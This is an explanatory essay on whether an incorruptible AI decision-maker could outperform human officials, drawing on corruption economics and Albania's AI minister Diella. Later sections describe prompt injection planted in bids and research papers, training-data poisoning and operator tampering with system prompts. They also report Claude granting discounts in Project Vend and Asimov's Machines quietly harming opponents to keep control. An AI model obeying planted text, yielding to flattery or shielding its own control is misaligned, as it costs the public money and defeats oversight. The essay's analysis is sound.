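# Could an incorruptible AI decision-maker be trusted more than human rulers?

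## The case for a machine ruler and what trusting a ruler involves

An AI decision-maker is an AI system whose choices take effect as public decisions, from awarding one contract to running a whole economy. People proposed handing such decisions to machines long before any machine could make them. They usually argue that some human officials take bribes and favor their friends, and that no official can read everything that bears on a decision. Albania acted on the idea in 2025, when it appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025).

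The strongest case for a machine ruler begins with the claim that a bribe would give it no reason to change a decision. A human official can spend a bribe on a house, school fees or the next campaign, but an AI system has no home, relatives or later career to provide for. It can also read every bid, old contract and inspection report before a committee could meet, and its operators can log each step for anyone to inspect. Bribery among human officials persists despite centuries of laws against it, so even a machine that makes mistakes might do better than officials who make mistakes and also steal.

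### From Asimov's mayor to the benevolent dictator

Isaac Asimov put this argument into fiction in his short story "Evidence", published in September 1946. A district attorney named Stephen Byerley runs for mayor, and an opponent accuses him of being a robot in human shape, which would bar him from office. The first of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids robots to harm a human being, so Byerley can answer the charge by hitting someone. He punches a heckler before an audience of millions and wins the election. Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, then tells him she is sorry he is human, because a robot would make the best ruler available. LitCharts, a study guide, sums up the merits she sees in robots as ethics, level-headedness and lack of corruption.

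Calvin also points out that the First Law would not stop a robot from hitting another robot, and hints that the heckler was one. Byerley's own campaign had spread the rumour that he could not strike a man. He would never take a bribe, but he probably won office by a staged deception. In the sequel, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley heads a world government and four great Machines manage the economy. When the Machines begin to make small errors, Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate and harm people who oppose the Machines. The Machines do this without bribes or instructions, because they have calculated that their own continued control is best for humanity.

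In *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, discussed a machine ruler as a real possibility rather than as fiction. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book setting out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle's French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), describes a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on production and the market, use average human psychology to work out how things were likely to develop, and find the most favourable decision. He wrote that it might one day make up for the failings of politicians and their usual apparatus. His case for the machine rests only on its computing power, and he does not mention bribery.

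Dubarle doubted the machine's ability to predict because people react to what it does, which changes the rules of the game during play. He cited the Gallup poll's failure to foresee President Truman's re-election a few weeks earlier. He saw only two ways to make such a game stable. Either most players stay too unaware to react, and skilled players exploit that, or most players have enough goodwill to leave the decisions to a privileged few. He thought the result could be a world worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) accordingly treats the article as a dystopia.

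Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length but thought the machine was far too crude to seize power. He feared instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He also warned that any decision machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, however foolish they turn out to be, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its makers would have. His remark about crudeness is now out of date, but neither warning depends on it.

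This idea is now called the benevolent AI dictator. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, finds a version of it in an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested, while stressing deep uncertainty, that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward.

### How many people want one

Much of the appeal of a machine ruler comes from distrust of politicians. In France, Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults aged 18 to 34 believe few or none of their elected officials are honest, compared with 33% of those aged 50 and over. But people who distrust politicians may not want a machine to decide instead. In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, polled 1,103 participants in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better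 decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked which of several ways of settling community matters they liked best, only 3.7% picked an AI that would decide for them, and 8.4% picked a human who would decide for them. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

The stakes matter too, since 70.6% of these participants said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even on the assumption that it decides more accurately than humans. The sample came from an online recruitment service and two thirds of it was under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 36.6% and 3.7% is too wide for the sample to explain. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found similar reluctance in a much larger American survey. Fewer than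 one in ten of its 5,154 adults would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. An "AI Mayor" that stood for election in 2022 received only 516 votes, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports the widely repeated figure that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. In *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, which appear to be the underlying numbers. These separate ratings put chatbots well ahead, but they do not show that 58% of people would choose a chatbot over an elected official.

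### A town chooses a road contractor

Suppose a town has to resurface a road, and three firms bid for the work. The townspeople pay for the road and drive on it, but they leave it to the town engineer to read the bids and pick a winner. Economists call the townspeople the *principal* and the engineer their *agent*, who decides on their behalf but may have other aims. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe this relationship as a control problem, because the principal lacks the competence or the information to oversee the agent fully. A resident who hits a pothole two winters later cannot tell whether the engineer chose badly, the firm cheated or the frost was unusually hard.

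*Corruption* is the use of public office for private gain. It includes kickbacks, as when the winning firm passes 5% of the contract price back to the engineer, and favours, as when the engineer steers the job to a brother-in-law and takes no money. An honest mistake is not corruption, however much it costs.

Now suppose the town must accept the lowest bid from a "responsible" firm. The engineer has to decide which firms are responsible, and so has *discretion*, the freedom to choose where no rule determines the answer. The engineer can use that discretion to reject a cheap firm that would botch the job, or to reject an honest firm because a rival has paid a bribe.

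The engineer knows things that are not in any of the bids. For example, the lowest bidder lost its best foreman last month, and water has stood at the bottom of the hill every March since a farmer filled in a ditch. This is *local knowledge*, which is what people on the spot know about their own circumstances. Much of it is unrecorded and soon out of date.

An AI system that replaced the engineer would still be an agent in the economists' sense. Wuttke and colleagues argue that, although it has no self-interest, its outputs can depart from what the principal wants because of skewed training data, errors in the model or a badly defined *objective*, the goal that its makers build or train it to pursue. If the objective is the lowest price per square metre this year, a system that follows it perfectly will buy thin asphalt, and the town will have to pay again in six years.

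The harm an AI decision-maker could do depends on how much it controls. If it decides only this tender, the town publishes the criteria, the bids are on paper, a losing firm can complain, and the worst outcome is one bad road. If it ran the whole public works agency, it would also write the tenders and choose which roads to mend, weighing a school crossing against a bus route, and one flaw in its judgement could affect every contract. If it ran an economy, it would have to decide how much bitumen, diesel and labour should go to roads instead of hospitals. Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind ever has the facts needed for such a plan. A system's success in picking contractors is not a reason to let it draw up the national budget.

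### Honest, able, and after the right things

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It gives three grounds for trust, which are ability, or skill at the task in question; benevolence, or wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it; and integrity, or holding to principles that person finds acceptable. Applied to a ruler, these become the questions of whether it is able, whether its aims are right, and whether it is honest. Honesty here means only not selling or bending decisions for private advantage, so it matches integrity slightly imperfectly, since acceptable principles seem to belong as much with aims as with honesty.

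A ruler can pass any two of these tests and fail the other. One engineer is honest and means well but has never heard about the ditch. Another is honest and knows every drain in the town, but believes that roads exist to move cars quickly and so narrows the pavements outside the school. A third knows the town and wants good roads for it, but takes a 5% cut.

Calling a ruler incorruptible addresses its honesty, but not its ability or its aims. The usual argument for a machine ruler does address ability, since a machine can process a great deal of data, but it can process only the data it receives, and it may have none about a local ditch. The argument doesn't address aims. An incorruptible machine will still narrow the pavements if its objective rewards traffic speed. Asimov could give his robot good aims because he wrote the Three Laws himself, but a town that buys an AI system gets whatever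 objective the supplier and the council manage to specify. Many people seem to distinguish between the tool and its makers. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 figures, 55% trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies behind them.

Americans, too, trust AI more in some respects than in others. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do various things. Some 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to "provide accurate information", compared with 32% to "make unbiased decisions" and 23% to "make ethical decisions". These tasks correspond roughly to ability, honesty and aims. A majority of respondents (56%) had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, even though impartiality ought to be its main strength.

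Trust can also rise while people feel less in control. Wuttke and colleagues gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare or bail decisions, some made with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When the descriptions stressed that officials could not follow the system's reasoning, that officials could not go back to working without it, or that citizens had no way to challenge it, trust and perceived control both fell sharply.

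### Why economists test motives and knowledge separately

Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did much to found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), models politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests in office much as they would in a shop. Older economic theory often treated government as a well-meaning body that would fix a problem once somebody pointed it out. In the public choice model, a self-interested engineer with complete information on all three firms may still give the contract to the one that pays a bribe. The remedies are incentives, such as sealed bids, audits and the risk of losing the next election.

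Ludwig von Mises and Hayek, arguing against central planning between the 1920s and the 1940s, largely granted the planners' good intentions for the sake of argument, but claimed that the plan would still fail because the planners knew too little. In *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson (2004) combined this doubt about rulers' knowledge with doubt about their motives. By their test, a political or economic system is robust if it still works tolerably when its rulers are less benevolent than one would hope, and also when they know less than one would hope.

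Testing a ruler's honesty and competence separately shows which one is lacking. If a town's engineers are both corrupt and ignorant, nobody can tell from its bad roads which defect to correct. Fixing one can also make the other worse. Removing the engineers' discretion stops them from selling contracts, but it also stops them from dealing with a problem such as a bad ditch.

The proposal to build an incorruptible machine would thus make half of an old thought experiment real. If the machine is perfectly honest, any remaining failure must come from what it does not know, how it reasons or what it aims for. Incorruptibility alone does not even make it benevolent in Boettke and Leeson's sense, which also requires good aims.

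Boettke and Leeson used their test to argue for markets and limited government, but one can accept the method without accepting that conclusion. Bruno Frey (1997) objected to designing institutions around the worst case at all, arguing that rules written for knaves drive out the public spirit of people who aren't. His objection is weaker for an AI system, which has no public spirit to drive out, but it still applies to the clerks and inspectors who work alongside it.

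The fair comparison is between a real AI system, including its supplier, its contract and the staff who enter its data, and real officials working under the scrutiny of auditors, courts, newspapers and voters. *All Watched Over* argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were all saints or geniuses. Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised the "nirvana approach" in economics, which judges a real arrangement against an ideal one. Both sides of this debate are prone to it. Enthusiasts compare a flawless machine with a corrupt councillor, while sceptics compare an error-prone chatbot with a wise, experienced engineer of a kind that few towns employ.

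If that is right, a machine that replaced both the official and the checks would have to outperform the whole arrangement, which is much harder than outperforming one engineer. But a town could also keep its auditors and courts and change only who reads the bids. The gain would depend on how well the town's checks already work. If the auditor, the judge and the newspaper's owner are all friends of the contractor, even a mediocre machine might be an improvement, as long as those friends don't choose it. An incorruptible machine would help less in a town where they do their jobs, because the engineer there has less opportunity to steal.

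## What an official who cannot be bribed would save

Suppose the town engineer awards the road contract for 100,000 euros and the winning firm passes 5,000 of it back. If the firm would otherwise have kept that 5,000 as profit, and it builds the road it promised, the bribe has only moved money from the firm to the engineer. Olken and Pande (2012) consider this possibility in *Corruption in Developing Countries* and add that if officials accept low salaries because they expect bribes, corruption could in theory have no net cost. But the evidence they review suggests that the costs can be severe, because bribes change what firms and officials do.

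### From the bribe to the bad road

A bribe works like a tax on the person who pays it. Olken and Pande describe a study in which researchers' assistants, dressed as truckers' helpers, rode along on more than 300 trips to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. They saw drivers make over 6,000 illegal payments to police and weigh-station staff, mostly of 50 cents to a dollar, or a pack or two of cigarettes. The payments made up 13% of the marginal cost of a trip, more than the driver's wage, which made up 10%. Firms in Uganda reported paying bribes equal to about 8% of their total costs. Such costs may lead a business to raise its prices or keep it from opening at all.

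The harm can also be much larger than the bribe. Weigh stations are meant to keep overloaded trucks off the road, so an officer who lets one through for a dollar may cost the public far more in repairs. Similarly, an engineer who sells the road contract will favour the firm that offers the largest bribe, which may well be the one that plans to lay thin asphalt. The town would then have to rebuild the road years early because the engineer took 5,000 euros.

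Officials who take bribes also have a reason to keep procedures slow, since nobody pays to speed up a process that is already quick. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) describe how the Indian state of Bihar told its district officials to send money to a village council whenever the council's account fell below 100,000 rupees. The officials ignored the instruction and kept making the councils bargain for funds. In *A Theory of Misgovernance*, Banerjee argues that red tape and corruption arise because governments often act where markets fail and because they cannot fully control their staff. A cheap permit or a subsidised clinic place is worth more than its official price, so the clerk who hands it out can demand a bribe.

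A machine with no use for money would have no reason to do any of this, but it would still enforce whatever red tape the council had already written.

### Klitgaard's formula and a machine without greed

The economist Robert Klitgaard, in *Controlling Corruption* (1988), summed up the conditions for corruption in a formula:

C = M + D − A

Corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The terms have no units, so the formula is a checklist rather than a calculation. Monopoly means only one official can grant what the applicant needs. If three offices issue the same permit, an applicant asked for a bribe at one can go to another. Accountability is how likely the official is to be caught and punished.

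Klitgaard's formula describes how much opportunity officials have for corruption. It has no term for greed, because he takes it for granted that some officials will take money if they can. An AI decision-maker removes the official's greed but may make the conditions in the formula worse. If one system awards every road contract in the country, a firm that it wrongly rates as unreliable cannot bid in another town instead. The system also keeps the engineer's discretion, because it still has to decide which firms are "responsible". It could strengthen or weaken accountability. Complete logs would help an auditor, but they may not show why the system made a decision, and nobody can threaten a machine with prison or the loss of an election.

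These conditions do damage even without bribery, because they make mistakes hard to escape or challenge. They also make control of the system more valuable to anyone who wants money, including people who could gain access to it through its builders.

### How much waste is corrupt

Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), in *Active and passive waste in government spending*, tried to measure how much of the waste in Italian public purchasing was corrupt. They call waste *active* if it benefits the official who makes the decision, for example through a kickback, and *passive* if it does not. If a hospital overpays for printers because its clerk doesn't know the going rate, the waste is passive. The data came from a government survey of 6,068 purchases of 21 generic goods, such as paper, desks and laptops, by 208 public bodies.

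The method relies on these bodies having been able to choose whether to buy through a central agency. In 2000 Italy set up Consip, which negotiates a price with a supplier and lets any public body order at that price. Using Consip was compulsory for some bodies in some years, but in practice they could buy elsewhere by declaring that its products did not suit them. An official who overpays for chairs in return for a kickback would lose it by switching to Consip, while one who overpays out of ignorance would lose nothing. So if the bodies that usually pay the most are also the most likely to switch, their high prices are probably passive waste.

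Bandiera and colleagues concluded that 83% of the waste was passive, leaving 17% as active waste. In an earlier version of the paper, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2008) reported that central government paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods.

Later work on the same data also suggests that public bodies overpaid out of ignorance. In *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) found that after Consip entered the market for a good, public bodies paid 22% less for it even when they bought it without Consip. The savings came mainly from less competent buyers and from complex goods such as laptops and projectors. Prices did not seem to go back up when a Consip agreement expired, so the buyers had probably learned from its published prices what a laptop should cost. Lotti and colleagues note that a public benchmark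 may also discourage kickbacks, because it makes an inflated price look suspicious, so some of the 22% saving could come from reduced corruption.

### A budget of 100

This example assumes that 21 of a purchasing budget of 100 is waste. FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Competence and Procurement Renegotiations* reports the Italian study's estimate that public bodies would save 21% if they all paid as little as the buyer at the 10th percentile of prices. Under the Italian shares, corruption accounts for about 3.6 of the waste (21 × 0.17) and inefficiency for about 17.4 (21 × 0.83). The table shows how different machines would change these losses.

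| Who buys | Lost to corruption | Lost to inefficiency | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.6 | 17.4 | 21.0 |
| Honest machine, no more efficient than they are | 0 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Honest machine that halves inefficiency | 0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Honest machine that is a quarter less efficient | 0 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

Ending bribery alone recovers 3.6 of the 100, and that figure is generous because it counts all active waste as bribery. The gain disappears if the machine increases inefficiency by more than about a fifth (17/83), regardless of the total rate of waste. On these figures, a machine that avoided overpaying out of ignorance would save much more than one that only refused kickbacks.

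### Theft that prices do not show

The Italian shares may not hold for other kinds of spending, or in other countries. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. When the roads were finished, engineers dug up samples to measure the materials, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken used these to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. He also built test roads, with no theft, to allow for materials that are normally lost during construction.

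On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Almost all of the gap came from quantities. Villages reported the correct price for gravel but more gravel than the engineers found in the road. A study of prices alone would have found almost no corruption there, so the Italian figures could understate this kind of theft. If all of the missing money was stolen, ending theft in these villages would save 24 out of every 100, compared with 3.6 in the Italian example.

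It is less clear that an AI decision-maker could save the money missing from the road projects. The receipts it checked would show the right prices but false quantities, so somebody would still have to dig into the road to measure the materials. Olken tested that kind of inspection by telling a random group of villages in advance that government auditors would definitely come, when the usual chance was about 4%. Missing spending on the roads was 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit and 27.7% in the others. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, since one analysis puts the reduction at 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5.

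Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly lapses such as absent receipts or a skipped tender, which did not prove theft. Relatives of the project head also became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Olken says project heads may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but he thinks it more likely that project heads partly replaced theft with favours.

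The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing spending there fell to about 6%. The threat of an audit worked because these officials wanted to keep their jobs, and an AI decision-maker would not have that motive unless its makers gave it one.

### Automatic payments in Bihar

Banerjee and colleagues tested a reform in Bihar that went further and took some officials out of the decision. It applied to a national scheme that guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Under the old system, village councils received money in advance and accounted for it later. When a council ran out, it had to ask two higher levels of government for more, which took three months on average. Officials could add invented "ghost workers" to the payroll, and by the time an auditor arrived, real workers might have moved away or forgotten which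 days they had worked.

Under the new system, a council official entered each worker's name and earnings, which automatically released the money without approval from higher levels. The system used no AI, but it replaced human decisions with a fixed rule.

Banerjee and colleagues point out that this could have increased theft. Only the village official could steal directly, and the officials above him took a cut. Village heads estimated these cuts at 21% to 30% of the scheme's spending. Without them, the village official could keep more of whatever he stole. But auditors could now check the names while memories were fresh.

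The state introduced the system in 69 randomly chosen administrative areas and kept the old one in 126 others. Over the seven-month experiment, spending was 24% lower under the new system. A survey of 9,670 households found no matching fall in actual work, and if anything a small rise. The number of apparent ghost workers fell by 5%, and the median official declared about 10% less in cash, savings and other movable assets. Together, these results are good evidence that the reform reduced theft, although the survey is imprecise because few of the households had worked on the scheme.

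The villagers gained very little. Household consumption did not change, and workers waited longer for their pay. In the first months, workers waited 70 days on average under the old system and 46 days longer under the new one. Part of the delay arose because council officials had to travel to another office to enter the data and often put it off. The savings went to the federal government, which funded the scheme.

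Officials who had lost income lobbied against the reform, and Bihar dropped it in April 2013. Their argument was plausible because the only figures available then showed that spending had fallen and payments were arriving later. India later adopted a similar system almost nationwide, and spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed down for years. Banerjee and colleagues had no household survey for the national reform, so they infer from the Bihar results that this drop also reflected less theft.

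### When the machine refuses the wrong people

Lower spending can also mean that people are not receiving benefits they are entitled to. This could happen if a state released subsidised grain only to customers who proved their identity with a fingerprint scan.

The fingerprint scan would stop a shopkeeper from claiming grain for customers who do not exist, but not from scanning a real customer's finger and handing over less grain than they were owed. Some entitled customers would also be refused because their fingerprints were too worn to read or because nobody had registered them. The state would spend less, partly because there was less theft and partly because some families went without grain.

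Biometric checks can also work in people's favour. Banerjee and colleagues summarise *Building State Capacity* (2016), a study by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar of the same jobs scheme in Andhra Pradesh. Workers there used biometric smartcards to collect their wages through local banks. They received more money, and the government spent no more than before. The cards made it harder for officials and banks to collude against the workers.

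Spending falls when an incorruptible system stops theft, but it also falls when the system rejects valid claims. In Bihar, it took a large household survey to tell the two apart. A government that judged its AI decision-maker by the budget alone could count benefits wrongly denied to hungry families as savings.

### What honesty leaves untouched

Most of the loss in the Italian example does not come from bribes. Some passive waste comes from rules meant to prevent theft, so economists have tested giving officials more freedom. Much of it seems to come from unskilled buyers. FREE Policy Briefs cites a Russian study that attributed over 40% of the variation in prices for the same product to the officials and organisations in charge of the purchase. An AI system with good price data could probably reduce this variation for standard goods. But in Italy, publishing Consip's prices seems to have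 saved some of the same money without replacing any officials.

Favouritism can also be legal and involve no bribe. A council might require every bidder to have had a depot in the district for ten years, knowing that only one firm has. An AI decision-maker that applies the rule faithfully will give that firm the contract every time, whereas an engineer might have found a way to let a better firm in.

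Finally, officials can carry out a bad policy honestly. Suppose the council decides to widen the road to a factory that is about to close. The tender is open, the price is fair, and the contractor lays all the gravel it bills for. The town has spent all 100 on a road nobody needs, but neither the Italian method nor the Indonesian one would count any of it as waste.

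## How private interests can still reach an AI official

Suppose the town replaces its engineer with an AI system that has no use for money. The road firm that used to pay the engineer 5,000 euros still wants the contract, so it will look for somebody else to pay. Any of the people who chose the system, wrote its instructions or entered the records it relies on may be able to change who wins. The firm might also influence the decision without paying anyone, through the bid it writes for the system to read.

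A bribe can buy more when many towns share one system. Suppose 300 towns each award a road contract worth 100,000 euros, and winning firms typically pay a 5% kickback. A firm that wanted all 300 contracts would have to bribe 300 engineers, any of whom might refuse or call the police. If one system awards them all, one person able to alter it could sell all 300 for 1.5 million euros. Investigators would only have to watch the few people with access to the system, but the towns benefit from this only if somebody independent does watch them.

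### People who build and buy the system

The contract for an AI system is itself a public contract, so human officials have to award at least that one. They also decide who will run the system.

In Albania that job went to the National Agency for the Information Society, or AKSHI, which runs the state's online services. The agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on a government website. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. Reuters (2025) reported that it would manage and award all public tenders, and Rama said it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". He also claimed Diella was immune to bribes, intimidation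 and favouritism, according to Tirana Times.

Diella was probably never legally a minister. According to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), observers saw the appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. The president's decree of 15 September left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The head of the government was therefore in charge of an official that nobody was supposed to be able to influence. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that a month later the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot".

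In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The two officials were put under house arrest. The newspaper Koha pointed out that their agency still controlled Diella, along with much of the government's other online infrastructure. Rama responded that "we have to wait and see".

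Prosecutors allege that senior officials at the agency behind Albania's AI minister rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports this, summarising work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur's kidnappers threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about 59 million euros in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than 40 million euros, but an appeal court later overturned part of the seizure.

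As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. The allegations remain unproven. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with it. There would have been little reason to, since it had no contracts to award. But if the charges are true, the people with the most control over Diella were selling contracts. If Diella had been awarding tenders, they could have decided what it read and what instructions it followed.

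The government now describes Diella's role more modestly, though not consistently. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into public purchasing, according to a press release from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November, according to a headline on the news site 24 Ore, Rama was aiming for a purchasing process run entirely through AI. That same month, the government said in the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* that technology would support every step of the process but people would still make the decisions. In a speech included in the same document, Rama said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids.

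An adviser with that much influence could decide who wins a contract without signing it. If Diella approves a specification that only one firm can meet, the human committee that makes the final decision can choose only that firm. The committee might also get used to accepting Diella's rankings, particularly if members have to write a long explanation to disagree but only tick a box to agree.

### People who can change its instructions

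A chatbot's behaviour depends partly on its training and partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes in ordinary language. Training a large model takes months, but an operator can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, and users normally don't see it.

Elon Musk has openly changed the answers given by Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day a new version named low birth rates instead. *The New York Times* (2025) described the episode in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. It also put political questions to successive versions and found that by July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them.

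Musk was entitled to change his own company's product. But with the same access, the owner of a purchasing system could just as easily make it favour a firm. Other people may have that access too. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the instructions without permission and bypassed its review process. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts, which made later changes easier for outsiders to trace.

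People noticed both changes quickly because Grok answers in public and its answers were odd. A change that deducted two points out of a hundred from one firm's bids would be much harder to spot. The firm would lose a few close contests, and nobody outside the operator's office would have any reason to look at the instructions.

The US government has treated a maker's influence over its own model as a security risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to remove two restrictions on their military use, one on lethal autonomous weapons and one on surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain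 risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract allowed. At the hearing in May, the judges had asked both sides about the "black box" nature of the company's technology, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

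The court was reviewing whether the government's fear was reasonable, and it gave the government a lot of leeway, so the ruling does not mean that Anthropic had altered Claude to thwart the Pentagon or was going to. The court had earlier said that it would not lightly override the Pentagon's security judgements during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In August a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel label, finding that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept seeking a contract with the company.

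Whatever the government's motives, its argument applies to any public body that rents an AI system from a company, because the company can change the system after supplying it and the public body may not be able to tell. But taking control away from the company would give officials more influence over the system. Anthropic's restrictions, for example, limited what officials could do with Claude. If a town ran its own copy of a model, interference by the supplier would be less of a concern, but the risk of interference by the mayor would increase.

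### People who supply its data

Someone who cannot alter the system may still be able to mislead it, for example by submitting false receipts like those from the Indonesian villages.

Diella's planned design would make some of this cheating harder and some of it easier. Rama said in his November speech that every business would have a virtual file, filled automatically from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. A clerk who used to demand money for a certificate would lose that income. But the clerk who maintains the register of unpaid taxes could disqualify a firm from every tender in the country by entering a false debt. A human engineer who had worked with the firm for years might call to ask what had happened, but an automatic check would reject the firm each time, and the logs would show that the system had applied the rules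 correctly.

Private interests can also influence a model through its training data. In *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size* (2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden flaw. The number was roughly the same for their smallest model and for one more than 20 times larger, even though the larger model was trained on far more ordinary text. This is worrying because language models are trained on huge collections of web pages that almost anyone can add to. However, the flaw in this experiment only made the models produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. Training a model to prefer one road firm, without other changes that testers might notice, would probably be more difficult.

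### People whose applications it reads

A firm could write "give this firm full marks" in its bid. A human engineer reviewing the bid would dismiss the note or report the firm. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the bid as text, so it can mistake the note for an instruction from its operator. Developers train models to ignore such notes, and models have become better at this, but they still sometimes fail.

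*Nikkei Asia* (2025), in *'Positive review only'*, reported finding 17 research papers in which academics had planted messages asking AI reviewers for favourable treatment. The academics came from 14 universities and other institutions in eight countries. Whether any of the messages worked is unclear, but the academics evidently thought that some reviewers were passing papers to a chatbot, and they had only a publication to gain. A road contract would tempt more people to try this. Since copies of a model share its weaknesses, a firm that found a message that worked in one town could also use it in the other 299.

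Applicants may not even need to deceive the system if it is too eager to please them. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, and the shop lost money. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes and some free goods. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude announced a plan to end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

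Anthropic suspected that Claude's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree to customers' requests, even though nobody had bribed it. An official who gives public money to anyone who asks nicely is not corrupt in the sense used here, since the official gains nothing, but the public still loses the money. The money is also likely to go to people with the time and confidence to keep asking.

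In a second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to ordinary procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper, which helped less. When the shopkeeper asked whether it could be lenient with a customer, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, who enjoyed testing the shop's limits, so the trials probably exaggerate how often ordinary applicants would seek special treatment. But they may understate how hard a firm would try with a large contract at stake.

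### Language models in government roles

Private interests can also come from inside the system, since language models might themselves behave corruptly when they hold office. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, tested this by having models play government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a supreme court. Each simulated government had 21 to 28 of these roles. The models read about the state of the country and wrote what their institution would do, and a separate program passed on their messages and worked out the results.

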